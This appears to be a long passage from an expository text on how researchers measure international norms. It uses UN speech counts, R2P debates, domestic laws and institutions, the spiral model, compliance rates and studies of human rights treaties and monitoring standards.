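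The keyword searches can count irrelevant passages. "Trade" and "financ*" (any word that starts that way) count toward economic development, so a complaint about a trade dispute counts as a mention. This probably helps explain why the issue stayed near the top throughout. Hecht acknowledges that the search for democracy also picks up calls for a more democratic Security Council. The hand coding avoids such errors but depends on one scholar's judgment. Hecht tested that judgment by coding three of the years twice and rechecking all seventeen.

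The gap between the two measures is the most useful result for studying the life cycle. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, states join a cascade partly because they want to belong, and a government that advertises its own record shows that it wants others to see it as a certain kind of state. Governments discussed gender equality first and claimed it for themselves later, which is the pattern that a move from emergence to cascade would produce. But by Jurkovich's definition most of these six areas are values, not norms, because goals such as "fighting poverty" do not specify an act that a government could fail to perform. Hecht also distinguishes them from norms. The study therefore shows which values governments find attractive in a given year, and placing a specific norm in the life cycle would require coding for that norm.

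### Attention is not agreement

Counting mentions measures attention to a norm, not support for it, because opponents can mention it as often as supporters do. In October 2022, after North Korea fired a missile over Japan, the American ambassador complained in the Security Council that two members were blocking every attempt to update the sanctions. The Russian representative called further sanctions a "dead end". Both would add one to a count of speeches on sanctions.

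From 1992 to 2023, about one in six speeches by the Council's five permanent members mentioned UN sanctions. Peez and Scherzinger also coded the speakers' stances, which this figure doesn't measure, and found that the five were split. The United States, Britain and France supported sanctions throughout. Russia came to oppose them openly between about 2011 and 2014, and China did so around 2021. Most other members continued to support UN sanctions.

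Even a stance score does not show exactly what the speaker opposes. Scholars distinguish *validity contestation*, a dispute over whether a norm should hold at all, from *application contestation*, a dispute over whether or how an accepted norm applies to a case. A Russian speech against more sanctions on North Korea could be either. Peez and Scherzinger wanted to measure attitudes to sanctions in general, but each speech is usually about one country, so some of the opposition they found may be to sanctioning that country rather than to sanctions themselves.

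### The responsibility to protect

The responsibility to protect, or R2P, is the standard example of a norm that states jointly endorse but interpret differently. An international commission coined the term in 2001. At the 2005 World Summit, governments accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act through the Security Council, case by case, when a state manifestly fails to provide that protection.

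The Council at first had difficulty agreeing even to use R2P language. Gifkins describes six months of negotiation before it endorsed the summit's paragraphs in April 2006. China agreed only on condition that the text repeat the 2005 wording, and Russia was the last permanent member to consent. A resolution on Darfur that August also took six months, and the following year members removed R2P from a draft on the same conflict. From 2007 to 2010 the Council used R2P language in only one resolution.

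In March 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and the NATO-led intervention ended with the fall of the government. Studies of the language used at the UN found continued acceptance of R2P afterward, although many commentators concluded that the intervention had destroyed the consensus on it. From 2011 to 2014 the Council used R2P language in 26 resolutions, and Gifkins found that negotiators now agreed on it quickly. Powers found no drop in rhetorical acceptance at the UN and concluded that states had internalized the norm further. *Unbowed, unbent, unbroken?* (Scherzinger 2023) scored the tone of Council speeches and found that affirmative language stayed stable. Of the 136 states and organizations that invoked R2P, 65 percent were positive on balance.

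The rise from one resolution to 26 overstates the change, because diplomats reuse "agreed language", wording that states have accepted before. After the first few texts, copying the phrase is easier than leaving it out. Gifkins replies that repeating the phrase still reaffirms a shared commitment, and that some diplomats pressed to include it because they feared that leaving it out would look like a loss of interest. The fall in negotiating time is stronger evidence, since it shows that opponents no longer thought the phrase worth contesting.

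The wording that Council members no longer disputed covered only part of R2P. Diplomats told Powers that the phrase about each state's *primary* responsibility for its own people had become so commonplace that it no longer came up in negotiations. In Powers's two sets of tallies of who mentioned which part of R2P, China referred to states' primary responsibility eleven times and Russia five times. Neither is listed among the speakers who mentioned a responsibility shared with other states or one belonging to the Security Council. A state worried about intervention can endorse the primary responsibility because it leaves protection to the government concerned. The tallies suggest that Council members agreed on this responsibility but still disagreed about those of other states and the Council.

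Governments can also endorse R2P without committing to send troops. Each delegation had five minutes to speak in the General Assembly's 2026 debate on R2P, according to the United Nations transcript. The UN press release on the debate, *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*, has a headline that almost any government could accept. Criticism is more informative when saying something polite would be easier. Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reports that several powerful members spoke against the doctrine in the previous year's debate, and that some accused the UN of exceeding its mandate.

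### Why the same low count can mean opposite things

People rarely debate a norm that is unknown or settled, so debate should rise during a cascade and fall as the norm becomes internalized.

An invented series makes the difficulty clear. Suppose a norm spreads along the logistic curve used earlier for treaties, with a growth rate of 0.2 per year and the midpoint in year 20. Let *p* be the share of states that have adopted it. If the talk comes from adopters pressing holdouts, it should depend on how many of both there are, so let the share of speeches that mention the norm be

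*T* = 4*Mp*(1 − *p*),

where *M* is the highest share the talk ever reaches, here 60 percent.

| Year | States that have adopted the norm | Speeches that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 12% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 88% | 25% |
| 40 | 98% | 4% |

Solving for *p* gives ½(1 ± √(1 − *T*/*M*)), so every level of talk below the peak fits two levels of adoption. A researcher who finds the norm in 4 percent of a single year's speeches can't tell whether almost no states have adopted it or almost all have. Talk would also dwindle if a campaign won over a tenth of the world's governments and then collapsed before reaching its tipping point, as the temperance movement did.

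A count of the states that have adopted the norm, if one exists, immediately distinguishes year 0 from year 40, and the history of earlier arguments also helps. In year 0 the few speakers who mention the norm have to explain what it is and why anyone should want it, whereas in year 40 they can refer to it in passing. Resolutions in year 40 might still contain the standard wording, without anyone asking to reopen it. If a government breaks the norm, the reaction will usually show whether earlier silence reflected acceptance or ignorance of it.

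Talk about a norm doesn't always decline neatly. The UN schedules anniversaries and annual debates, which keep governments speaking about norms they might otherwise have stopped mentioning. Hecht's results on the environment show that claims rose after states had written their commitments into treaties, and nobody knows how many years later a decline would begin.

After 2000, Eastern European governments described themselves as democratic less often. This could mean that the norm had become taken for granted or that it was weakening. Many of these governments had sought European Union membership in the 1990s and gained it in 2004 or 2007, so they may have stopped announcing something that others no longer doubted. Hecht connects the decline with growing contestation of democracy. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether a government's references to democracy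 dropped soon after it joined, while its elections remained free, or later, as its leaders began to restrict the opposition.

### Reading silence

A researcher can learn more from a state's silence if the state would have been likely to speak had it disagreed. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a government is equally likely to accept or reject a norm, and then finds no mention of it in the government's General Debate speech. Because a speech has only fifteen minutes to cover all of world politics, perhaps 90 percent of governments that accept the norm and 95 percent of those that reject it would leave it out. The estimated chance that this government accepts the norm then falls only from 50 percent to 49.

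Silence when the Assembly's president asks for objections is more informative, because the question is specific and a single objection can force a vote. If every government that accepts the text stays silent, and 60 percent of those that reject it also stay silent to avoid standing alone, the chance that a silent government accepts the text rises from 50 percent to about 63 percent, which is still far from proof. The pandemic declaration was supposed to pass by consensus in September 2026, until the United States and a few other states objected. If they had stayed silent, the record would have shown no opposition.

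Hecht notes that a government with a poor record might also avoid a subject so as not to draw attention to that record. Such silence suggests that the government expects criticism, which is some evidence that the norm is strong, even though the government itself may be violating it. To identify this kind of silence, a researcher would look for governments that stopped boasting about their record when it got worse.

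A state that does not speak in a debate may have been represented by another speaker. In the Assembly's 2025 debate on R2P, 58 states and the European Union spoke on behalf of 99 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025). In 2026, 50 states and two regional organizations spoke for 89 countries, according to its *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). A count of individual speakers would treat an EU member as silent if only the EU spoke for it. The drop of ten countries may not reflect fading support, because the 2025 debate marked the norm's twentieth anniversary, which gave governments an extra reason to take part.

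## Domestic laws and institutions

Researchers usually treat domestic laws as stronger evidence than treaties or speeches that a government accepts a norm, because laws bind the government's own officials, while treaties and speeches are largely meant for other governments to see. Researchers use laws, agencies and official procedures to measure *institutionalization*, the degree to which states have built a norm into their rules and organizations.

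### Why a statute counts for more than a signature

Changing the law is usually harder than signing a treaty, because a government has to overcome whoever benefits from the old rules. *When norms clash* (Cortell and Davis 2005) describes how Japan gave up most of its remaining farm import quotas after losing an international trade case in late 1987. The ruling party lost its majority in the upper house in July 1989. The paper treats this loss as a result of the concession, although a bribery scandal and a new sales tax also hurt the party.

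A law also gives some people the job of applying it. Jurkovich cites the sociologist Max Weber, who thought this was the difference between law and convention. People obey both under pressure, but only law has a "staff of people" to enforce it. These employees have their own reasons, including their careers, to keep applying a rule after the politicians who passed it have lost interest. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, add that national institutions can uphold a norm when international ones fail, and vice versa. For example, the International Criminal Court's prosecutions are meant to complement those of national courts.

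Still, a law doesn't show that the public shares the norm behind it. Jurkovich gives the example of illegal film streaming. Most Americans probably know that American law prohibits it, but nobody in Jurkovich's college dormitory was ashamed of doing it.

### Scoring domestic salience

Cortell and Davis measure a norm's *domestic salience*, meaning how far people in a country's politics accept it as a guide to proper behavior. They look at the country's institutions and its *policy agenda*, which is what officials tell a domestic audience the country should do or intends to do. Officials usually give reasons and exceptions along with their plans, and these reasons and exceptions show how they interpret the norm. Cortell and Davis use the policy agenda instead of political discourse or actual policies. They consider discourse too hard to measure objectively, because a researcher would have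 to decide whose statements count and how many are enough. Policies are hard to interpret because many different policies can be consistent with the same norm.

| Salience | Policy agenda | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The norm is on the agenda in name, perhaps because the state joined a treaty, but other initiatives contradict it | Laws and agencies support a competing norm |
| Moderate | Officials adopt the norm but still debate its merits and argue for exceptions | Some institution incorporates the norm, but enforcement is inadequate and rival institutions survive |
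| High | Officials routinely use the norm to justify policies, and few people contest it | Regulations reinforce the norm, and people can complain about violations or an agency monitors compliance |

Cortell and Davis apply this scale to Japan and the norm of trade liberalization, under which governments should reduce tariffs and other barriers to imports. Japan joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1955, but it kept its import quotas under a reservation and did not revise the laws that contradicted the agreement. They score the norm's salience in this period as limited. By the 1970s Japan's tariffs were among the lowest in the world, but quotas and regulations still kept imports out, so a researcher who looked only at tariffs would have wrongly concluded that the norm was well established.

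The norm's salience in Japan rose from limited to moderate between 1975 and 1990. Cortell and Davis date the shift to the government of Zenko Suzuki (1980–1982), which amended the country's customs laws and created an Office of the Trade Ombudsman to hear complaints about import barriers. But parliament passed three resolutions against opening the rice market, and the number of regulations grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1985 to 1992, even though deregulation had been on the official agenda since 1986.

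Cortell and Davis score the 1990s as high. Japan's parliament ratified the agreement creating the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, in 1994, which gave it the force of domestic law. In January 1995 Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama told his cabinet that if Japanese or foreign critics asked for a regulation to be removed, the government should give reasons for keeping it. This is especially good evidence because the burden of justification had moved to the norm's opponents.

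A score of "high" still looks generous. Japan agreed to import rice equal to only 4 percent of its consumption in 1995 and 8 percent by 2000. In the early 1990s, more than 10,000 rules still required official permission or certification for some economic activity. By Cortell and Davis's own criteria, the survival of such institutions suggests a moderate score. Their more cautious claim that salience rose on several measures is well supported.

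An active campaign for a norm in one country does not show that the norm has yet to reach its tipping point internationally. Late adopters of suffrage no longer needed domestic pressure, but Japan, a late adopter of trade liberalization, still had a domestic campaign for it. The Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, campaigned for liberalization from the late 1970s into the 1990s, partly because it feared American and European retaliation.

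### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink introduced the spiral model in 1999 to explain how governments that abuse human rights come to respect them. Risse and Sikkink's chapter on the model is reprinted in Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017). In the model, activists whose own government ignores or represses them turn to allies abroad, who persuade other governments and international organizations to pressure that government. Repeated rounds of pressure can move the state through five phases.

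In the repression stage, the domestic opposition is too weak to challenge the government. Foreign organizations may have little information about abuses, since the most repressive governments cut off the contacts who would supply it. Few reports can therefore mean that abuses are either rare or severe.

Denial begins when campaigners publicize the abuses and the government rejects the criticism as interference in its internal affairs. The government usually appeals to national sovereignty and rarely says that human rights are worthless. Risse and Sikkink count denial as progress because a government that didn't care about its reputation would not bother to reply.

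In the tactical concessions stage, the government releases some prisoners or tolerates some protests, often to recover foreign aid. It stops disputing the norm but calls particular accusations false and its critics ignorant or "foreign agents". These concessions are easy to reverse, and a government can still crush a small movement by arresting its leaders. But the concessions give the opposition room to organize, and a government that keeps arguing about whether it broke a rule finds it harder to reject the rule again.

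*Prescriptive status.* The government accepts the norm as valid, even if abuses continue. Risse and Sikkink use four indicators, and expect to see all of them:

1. The state has ratified the relevant treaties, including their optional protocols.
2. Its constitution or domestic law contains the norm.
3. Citizens have an official way to complain about violations.
4. The government acknowledges the norm to every audience, no longer dismisses criticism as interference, and discusses it with the critics.

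In the rule-consistent behavior phase, officials comply with the norm out of habit and courts enforce it. Governments may never reach this phase if foreign attention fades once the worst abuses stop. Risse and Sikkink define the phase by compliance, so it can't also explain why states comply.

### From one state's phase to the system's stage

The spiral model assigns a phase to each state separately. A country might have ratified the convention against torture and its optional protocol, banned torture in its constitution and set up a complaints office. But if its diplomats welcome criticism at the UN while its interior minister tells voters that foreigners are meddling, it meets only three of the four indicators for prescriptive status and is still in the tactical concessions phase. A researcher who read only the legal texts would place it one phase too far along.

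Repeating the exercise for every state produces a distribution. Here are two invented worlds of 100 states each.

| Phase | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repression | 10 | 40 |
| 2. Denial | 30 | 10 |
| 3. Tactical concessions | 30 | 5 |
| 4. Prescriptive status | 20 | 10 |
| 5. Rule-consistent behavior | 10 | 35 |

The average phase is 2.9 in both worlds. In World A, most states are in the middle of the process, and 30 have accepted the norm. In World B, 45 have accepted it, more than a third, but half the states are still in repression or denial and few are in between. The norm may be cascading in World A and stuck in World B. But if only 20 states in World B had accepted it five years earlier, it may be spreading quickly there. To find out, a researcher would need distributions from at least two dates. The average also assumes that each step between phases is the same size, which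 nobody has shown.

In most of the countries the 1999 project studied, human rights norms gained prescriptive status between 1985 and 1995. Risse and Sikkink note that these countries had very different domestic politics, so purely domestic causes should have produced scattered dates. The clustering suggests an international process, though the end of the Cold War could have affected many of these countries at once.

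Girard's estimates for the norm of equality for lesbian, gay and bisexual people offer a finer-grained distribution. They cover 1990 to 2017 and use item response theory, according to PoliSciData's *Existing Norm Measurement Falls Short of Theoretical Advances*. Psychologists developed this method for exams, where a correct answer to a hard question reveals more ability than a correct answer to an easy one. In its simplest form, the chance that a state has law *j* is

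*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*ⱼ)),

where *θ* is how far the state has adopted the norm and *b*ⱼ is how demanding the law is. A state with *θ* = 0 has a 73 percent chance of having an easy law (*b* = −1) and a 12 percent chance of having a demanding one (*b* = 2). The researcher observes the laws and works backward to *θ*. But the calculation takes every law at face value, so one that officials ignore raises the estimate as much as one they enforce.

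### Laws that officials don't apply

Sociologists call a gap between formal rules and daily practice *decoupling*. A government may copy a law to satisfy donors or to join an international organization, with no intention of applying it. When there is a reward for passing a law, its passage is much weaker evidence that the government accepts the norm. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a government is equally likely to accept or reject a norm, and the government then passes a law on the subject. If 90 percent of governments that accept the norm would pass such a law, and 30 percent of those that reject it would, the chance that this government accepts it rises to 75 percent. If donors make aid conditional on the law, so that 80 percent of the rejecting governments would pass it too, the chance rises only to about 53 percent.

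Risse and Sikkink suggest examining what a government does after the pressure eases, or after an opposition that campaigned on human rights has taken power and no longer needs the issue. If the government still accepts the norm when doing so brings no obvious benefit, the earlier law was probably not passed only for appearances.

Decoupling can occur even when a government is sincere, because some governments can't control their police or army. Risse and Sikkink think leaders in Corazon Aquino's government in the Philippines may have believed in human rights but been too weak to impose them on the military. They also describe governments that spare prominent opponents while the police routinely torture ordinary criminal suspects, and they mention Mexico, Brazil and Turkey as countries where abuses coexisted with fairly open political competition. Foreign observers are likely to notice elections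 and new laws before they notice abuses in police cells.

### Laws passed for unrelated reasons

Governments also pass laws that happen to match an international norm. Japan's deregulation in the 1990s is partly an example. After the country's asset bubble burst, the Keidanren argued that fewer rules would revive the economy, and politicians of several parties came to agree. Cortell and Davis treat this as part of the rising salience of trade liberalization, but a government in a long recession might have cut regulations even without GATT.

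Official justifications help separate the motives, though here they were mixed. In March 1994 Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa presented reform both as good for Japan and as a way to meet its responsibilities to the international community. A researcher could also look for provisions that only the international norm would explain. After Japan lost a WTO case over its quarantine rules in 1998, it removed the offending procedures and tried to write compliant ones. Economic recovery did not require these changes, so they are better evidence of the norm's influence than general deregulation is.

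### Mercenaries and the problem of weak law

A norm can also be strong where the law is weak. The main example is the norm against mercenaries, which Percy (2007) uses in *Mercenaries* to study how legal and social norms relate.

When governments negotiated new protocols to the Geneva Conventions between 1974 and 1977, none opposed condemning mercenaries, but they had more trouble defining the term, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Under Article 47 of the first protocol, a person must meet all six criteria to be a mercenary. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law says they must, among other things, take a direct part in the fighting, be neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of its territory, and be motivated essentially by private gain, with a promise of much higher pay than comparable soldiers receive. Members of a warring party's armed forces don't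 count as mercenaries.

Almost anyone can escape this definition. A fighter can claim to believe in the cause, which is hard to disprove, or the government that hires him can enroll him in its army. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the definition excludes typical employees of Russia's Wagner Group and the former American company Blackwater. Duck of Minerva's *Suspected Mercenaries in Libya* repeats the historian Geoffrey Best's joke that a mercenary who fails to avoid it "deserves to be shot", along with his lawyer. The abstract of a talk by Percy in the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007) says the law has so many loopholes that states have never used it to control mercenaries and probably never could.

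Percy argues that the law on mercenaries is weak because the norm was strong, whereas the usual explanation is that states wanted weak law or didn't care enough to write a strong one. On this account, governments wrote into the definition what they found objectionable about mercenaries and what set them apart from other fighters, which made it morally precise but useless in court. The clause on motive supports this reading, because a government concerned only with practical control would have defined mercenaries by something easier to prove, such as a contract. The exemption for members of national armies fits both explanations, since it captures a real moral distinction and also protects useful units such as the French Foreign Legion.

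Percy's argument needs other evidence that the norm was strong, because weak law could also mean that states were indifferent. Article 47 is international law, but a country that copies its definition of a mercenary into a criminal code will have the same problem at home. A researcher who finds a statute and no convictions might wrongly conclude that nobody there objected to mercenaries.

According to García Iommi, an internalized norm has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation at the same time. A statute is direct evidence only of formal validity. A government that copies a law to please donors, for example, has enacted the norm without social recognition of it. The norm against mercenaries was widely recognized even though the law was badly designed.

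### Checking whether a law is applied

Legislators can create an agency and then give it too little money to do its job, so researchers should first compare its spending and number of investigators with its caseload. They should also check whether the agency can open investigations and demand documents on its own authority, and whether the officials it investigates can dismiss its head.

Records of complaints show whether people use an institution and what they get from it. Japan's trade ombudsman received 88 complaints in its first year and had heard 592 by April 1999. It made improvements in response to 197 of them and cleared up misunderstandings in another 125 in ways that promoted imports. Japanese firms lodged 359 of the complaints, so the office was not just a concession to foreigners. But after the first year, complaints averaged only about 30 a year. The totals can't show whether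 barriers fell or firms decided that complaining wasn't worth the trouble.

Prosecution figures need a similar comparison. Five prosecutions for torture in a year would suggest serious enforcement in a country with eight credible complaints, but very little enforcement in a country with two thousand. Whom the state prosecutes also matters, because if courts convict only junior guards, their superiors may have little reason to fear the law.

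Training takes longer to show results, but it teaches officials who never read the statute what it requires. Researchers should check whether the police academy teaches the rule to every recruit and requires them to pass an exam on it. A week-long workshop funded by a foreign donor is much weaker evidence, especially if the teaching stops when the grant runs out.

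## Compliance rates

A *compliance rate* measures what governments do, whereas treaties, speeches and statutes record what they have promised or ordered. The rate is the share of opportunities to break a norm in which a state kept to it, so a state that committed *v* violations in *n* opportunities has a rate of 1 − *v*/*n*. Violations are hard to count because governments hide them, but the number of opportunities is usually harder to determine.

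### Counting opportunities

A state has an opportunity to violate a norm only when it has both the means and a motive. Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s, so the fact that it lays no land mines isn't evidence of restraint. A state with a full arsenal and friendly neighbors has the means but little motive. Two violations give a compliance rate of 50 percent if there were four opportunities and 99 percent if there were two hundred, and often nobody knows how many there were.

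Most data on torture can't be used to calculate a rate, because researchers usually have only reports of abuse and don't know how many people the police detained. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) classifies a state as a violator if there is at least one reported incident of state torture, and as a systematic violator if there are at least 50. If the police in two countries each torture one detainee in every 100,000, a country that detains 1,000 people a year has a 1 percent chance of being classified as a violator that year. A country that detains a million is almost certain to be, although its police torture detainees at the same rate.

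In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) treats compliance as a matter of degree. Her torture index runs from 1 to 5 and depends largely on the adjectives in the US State Department's annual reports. "Occasional" torture scores 3, "common" torture 4 and "widespread" torture 5. When a second researcher recoded a fifth of the data, a standard measure of agreement between the two coders was 80 percent. The index is not a rate, because an official who calls torture "common" may mean the number of victims or the share of prisoners tortured.

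### What a clean record proves

Suppose states have had *n* independent opportunities to violate a norm and have never done so. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent, since any higher value would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

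*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred opportunities without a violation are therefore compatible with a true violation rate as high as 3 percent.

The bound depends heavily on what the researcher counts as an opportunity. In a hypothetical case, eight states have owned a weapon for fifty years and no one has used it.

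| What counts as an opportunity | *n* | Upper bound on the chance of use |
|---|---|---|
| Each year for each of the world's 193 states | 9,650 | 0.03% |
| Each year for each state that owns the weapon | 400 | 0.75% |
| Each war fought by an owner | 60 | 5% |
| Each war in which the weapon would have helped its owner | 10 | 26% |

(With only ten opportunities the shortcut gives 30 percent, so the last row uses the exact formula.)

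Only the last row counts occasions when a state had both the means and a motive. Even 26 percent may be too low, because the formula assumes that the opportunities are independent. If the same government made all ten decisions under the same president, they may provide little more evidence than a single decision.

The researcher also needs to know how often states would have used the weapon if no norm existed. If it is clumsy and expensive, they might have used it in only 10 percent of the wars in which it would have helped. Even with no norm, the chance of ten such wars without a single use would then be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. It would take 29 such wars to bring that chance below 5 percent. The same problem applies to the record of nuclear non-use since 1945, and statistics alone can't resolve it. Evidence that officials seriously considered using a weapon and decided against it is more informative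 than many additional years in which the question never came up.

### Joining treaties that are easy to obey

High compliance can also mean that a rule requires little. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with international agreements, that enforcement has little to do with it, and that most violations come from ambiguous rules or a lack of capacity. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. States choose which treaties to write and join, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

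Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem of interpreting compliance rates with a school board member who notices that orchestras make few mistakes even after their district cuts rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To interpret the number of mistakes, she would need to know how difficult the pieces were. Similarly, interpreting a treaty's compliance rate requires knowing what they call its *depth of cooperation*, meaning how much it changes states' behavior from what they would have done without it.

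Many arms control agreements were shallow by this standard. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze land-based missile launchers at about the existing number. The second agreement left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was very ambitious, and states violated it repeatedly. For example, it limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000.

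Downs and colleagues also use a model to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country would retaliate against cheating for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Apparent counterexamples include the missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War, which were deep and had no formal enforcement. But the Soviet political system was changing so much that it is hard to say how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaties.

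Perfect compliance with the nuclear ban treaty's ban on possession proves little about the norm's stage, because a compliance rate is more informative when a norm requires states to give up something they want.

### Do human rights treaties change behavior?

Human rights treaties are a better test in this respect because governments that use torture usually think they benefit from it. Hathaway assembled data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. She distinguishes *compliance* (a state's behavior matches the treaty) from *effectiveness* (the treaty changed that behavior).

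In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified UN treaties behaved slightly better than countries that had not. Parties to the UN convention against torture averaged 2.70 on the five-point scale, where lower is better, compared with 2.76 for other countries. The pattern reversed for several regional treaties. For example, parties to the regional torture convention in the Americas averaged 3.26, compared with 2.96 for non-parties. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, as had 47 percent of the countries where mass killing caused between 64,000 and 128,000 deaths in a year.

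Hathaway then used regression to estimate how each country would have behaved without the treaty, given its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and rating the year before. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices than expected, and several that were associated with worse ones. Fully democratic countries, however, tended to do better after ratifying. Her explanation is that a treaty lets a government express a position as well as accept an obligation, so where monitoring is weak, a government can win praise and relieve pressure for difficult reforms by ratifying.

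Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression) and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. States with more ratifications were more repressive, after allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression. In their model, an average autocracy with no links to international nongovernmental organizations has a 32 percent chance of practicing widespread repression if it has ratified none of the treaties and a 46 percent chance if it has ratified all six. With strong links, the chance for an autocracy that has ratified all six falls to 37 percent. They conclude that treaties are often empty promises, but that activists can use the norms in them to press governments to improve. The claim about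 activists is less certain than it seems, because a government that lets its citizens join foreign organizations may already be becoming less repressive.

The treaty result also weakened when the study allowed for differences between years that affected all countries. In that check, the estimated harm from treaties fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. This version of the model also left out past repression, so the two estimates are not perfectly comparable. Ratifications accumulated steadily over the period, so anything else that made countries' ratings worse over time could have looked like an effect of treaties.

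Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that ratification improves practices on average, and that most of the improvement occurs in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She attributes this to citizens organizing rather than to foreign pressure. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) reasons that people in stable democracies have little reason to organize around a treaty because they already have most of the rights in it, while people in stable autocracies have every reason to organize but little chance of success. People in the countries in between have both a motive and some prospect of winning. If so, an average over all countries would understate the effect in these countries, because it would include many others where there was no reason to expect one.

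Simmons supports the statistics with case studies, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel. These matter because ratifying a treaty and restraining the police may both result from a change of government, as when a country leaves dictatorship, without one causing the other. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) accept that Simmons's book demonstrates real improvements in some countries after they joined certain treaties. This doesn't establish an improvement everywhere, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that treaties are only for show.

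Selection may explain some of the negative results. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments that tortured more in one year were more likely to sign the UN torture convention in the next. Downs and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which states join treaties they would obey anyway, and this makes a treaty look more effective than it is. When states join despite torturing heavily, the treaty looks harmful. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of state is joining can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

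None of these estimates directly measures a norm's strength. If every government came to regard torture as unacceptable, whether or not it had ratified the treaty, members and non-members would behave alike and the treaty's estimated effect would be zero. The estimate would also be zero if nobody cared about the norm. Hathaway acknowledges that treaties could improve human rights in all countries in a way that comparisons between them would miss.

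### When monitors become stricter

All of these studies rely on reports by outside monitors, mainly the State Department and Amnesty International. Scores based on those reports showed no global improvement over some 35 years, even as democracy and human rights norms spread. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that monitoring became stricter. According to Moore's summary in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, monitors came to look harder for abuse, search in more places and count more kinds of acts as abuse. Governments reduced the worst abuses, and monitors turned their attention to lesser ones.

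Suppose monitors record 40 violations in a country in each of two decades, but detect 40 percent of violations in the first decade and 80 percent in the second. The real number fell from 100 (40/0.4) to 50 (40/0.8), although the recorded number did not change. If the real number had stayed at 100, the recorded number would have doubled to 80, and the country would appear to be getting worse.

The same arithmetic can distort comparisons between countries. A government that joins a treaty and admits inspectors might commit 60 violations, of which monitors find 80 percent, or 48. A closed government that commits 100 might have only 40 on record. Hathaway recognized this possibility in her own data. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested for it in a random sample of 15 states by comparing the State Department's reports on torture from three years before each state ratified the torture convention, the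 year it ratified, and three years after. The reports did not become systematically longer or more detailed, but standards could still have changed, since an official can describe the same beating as "rough treatment" one year and "torture" the next without adding length or detail.

Detection rates are unknown in practice, so Fariss estimates the change in standards indirectly, using a model related to the item response model that Girard applied to laws on gay rights. *θ* is a government's respect for rights in a given year, and each source of data has a difficulty *b*, which is how well a government must behave to get a good score from it. Earlier models kept *b* constant. Fariss lets it change from year to year for ratings based on the monitors' annual reports, but holds it fixed for records of events such as mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. If mass killings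 become rarer while the ratings stay flat, the estimated *b* for the ratings rises, which means good ratings have become harder to earn.

The model therefore depends on the assumption that records of killings are a stable yardstick. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that the model gives rare atrocities too much weight and common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment too little. They replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, ran the model again and still found improvement. When they treated all the indicators similarly, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied that their critique contained many factual errors and gave little evidence that standards had stayed the same.

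The random-number test suggests that the upward trend comes mostly from the records of killings, though it does not show that monitors' standards were constant. A government might kill fewer opponents but imprison more, and the model could score this as progress on human rights in general. The evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in mass killing than for a decline in torture.

In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss returned to the question of treaties with scores corrected for stricter monitoring, and found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for rights, not less. The correction reverses the earlier finding without any change in what governments did, so the reversal depends on accepting the correction. The correction also fits the sharp drop in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's estimate once they allowed for differences between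 years, because stricter monitoring would lower all countries' ratings at about the same time.

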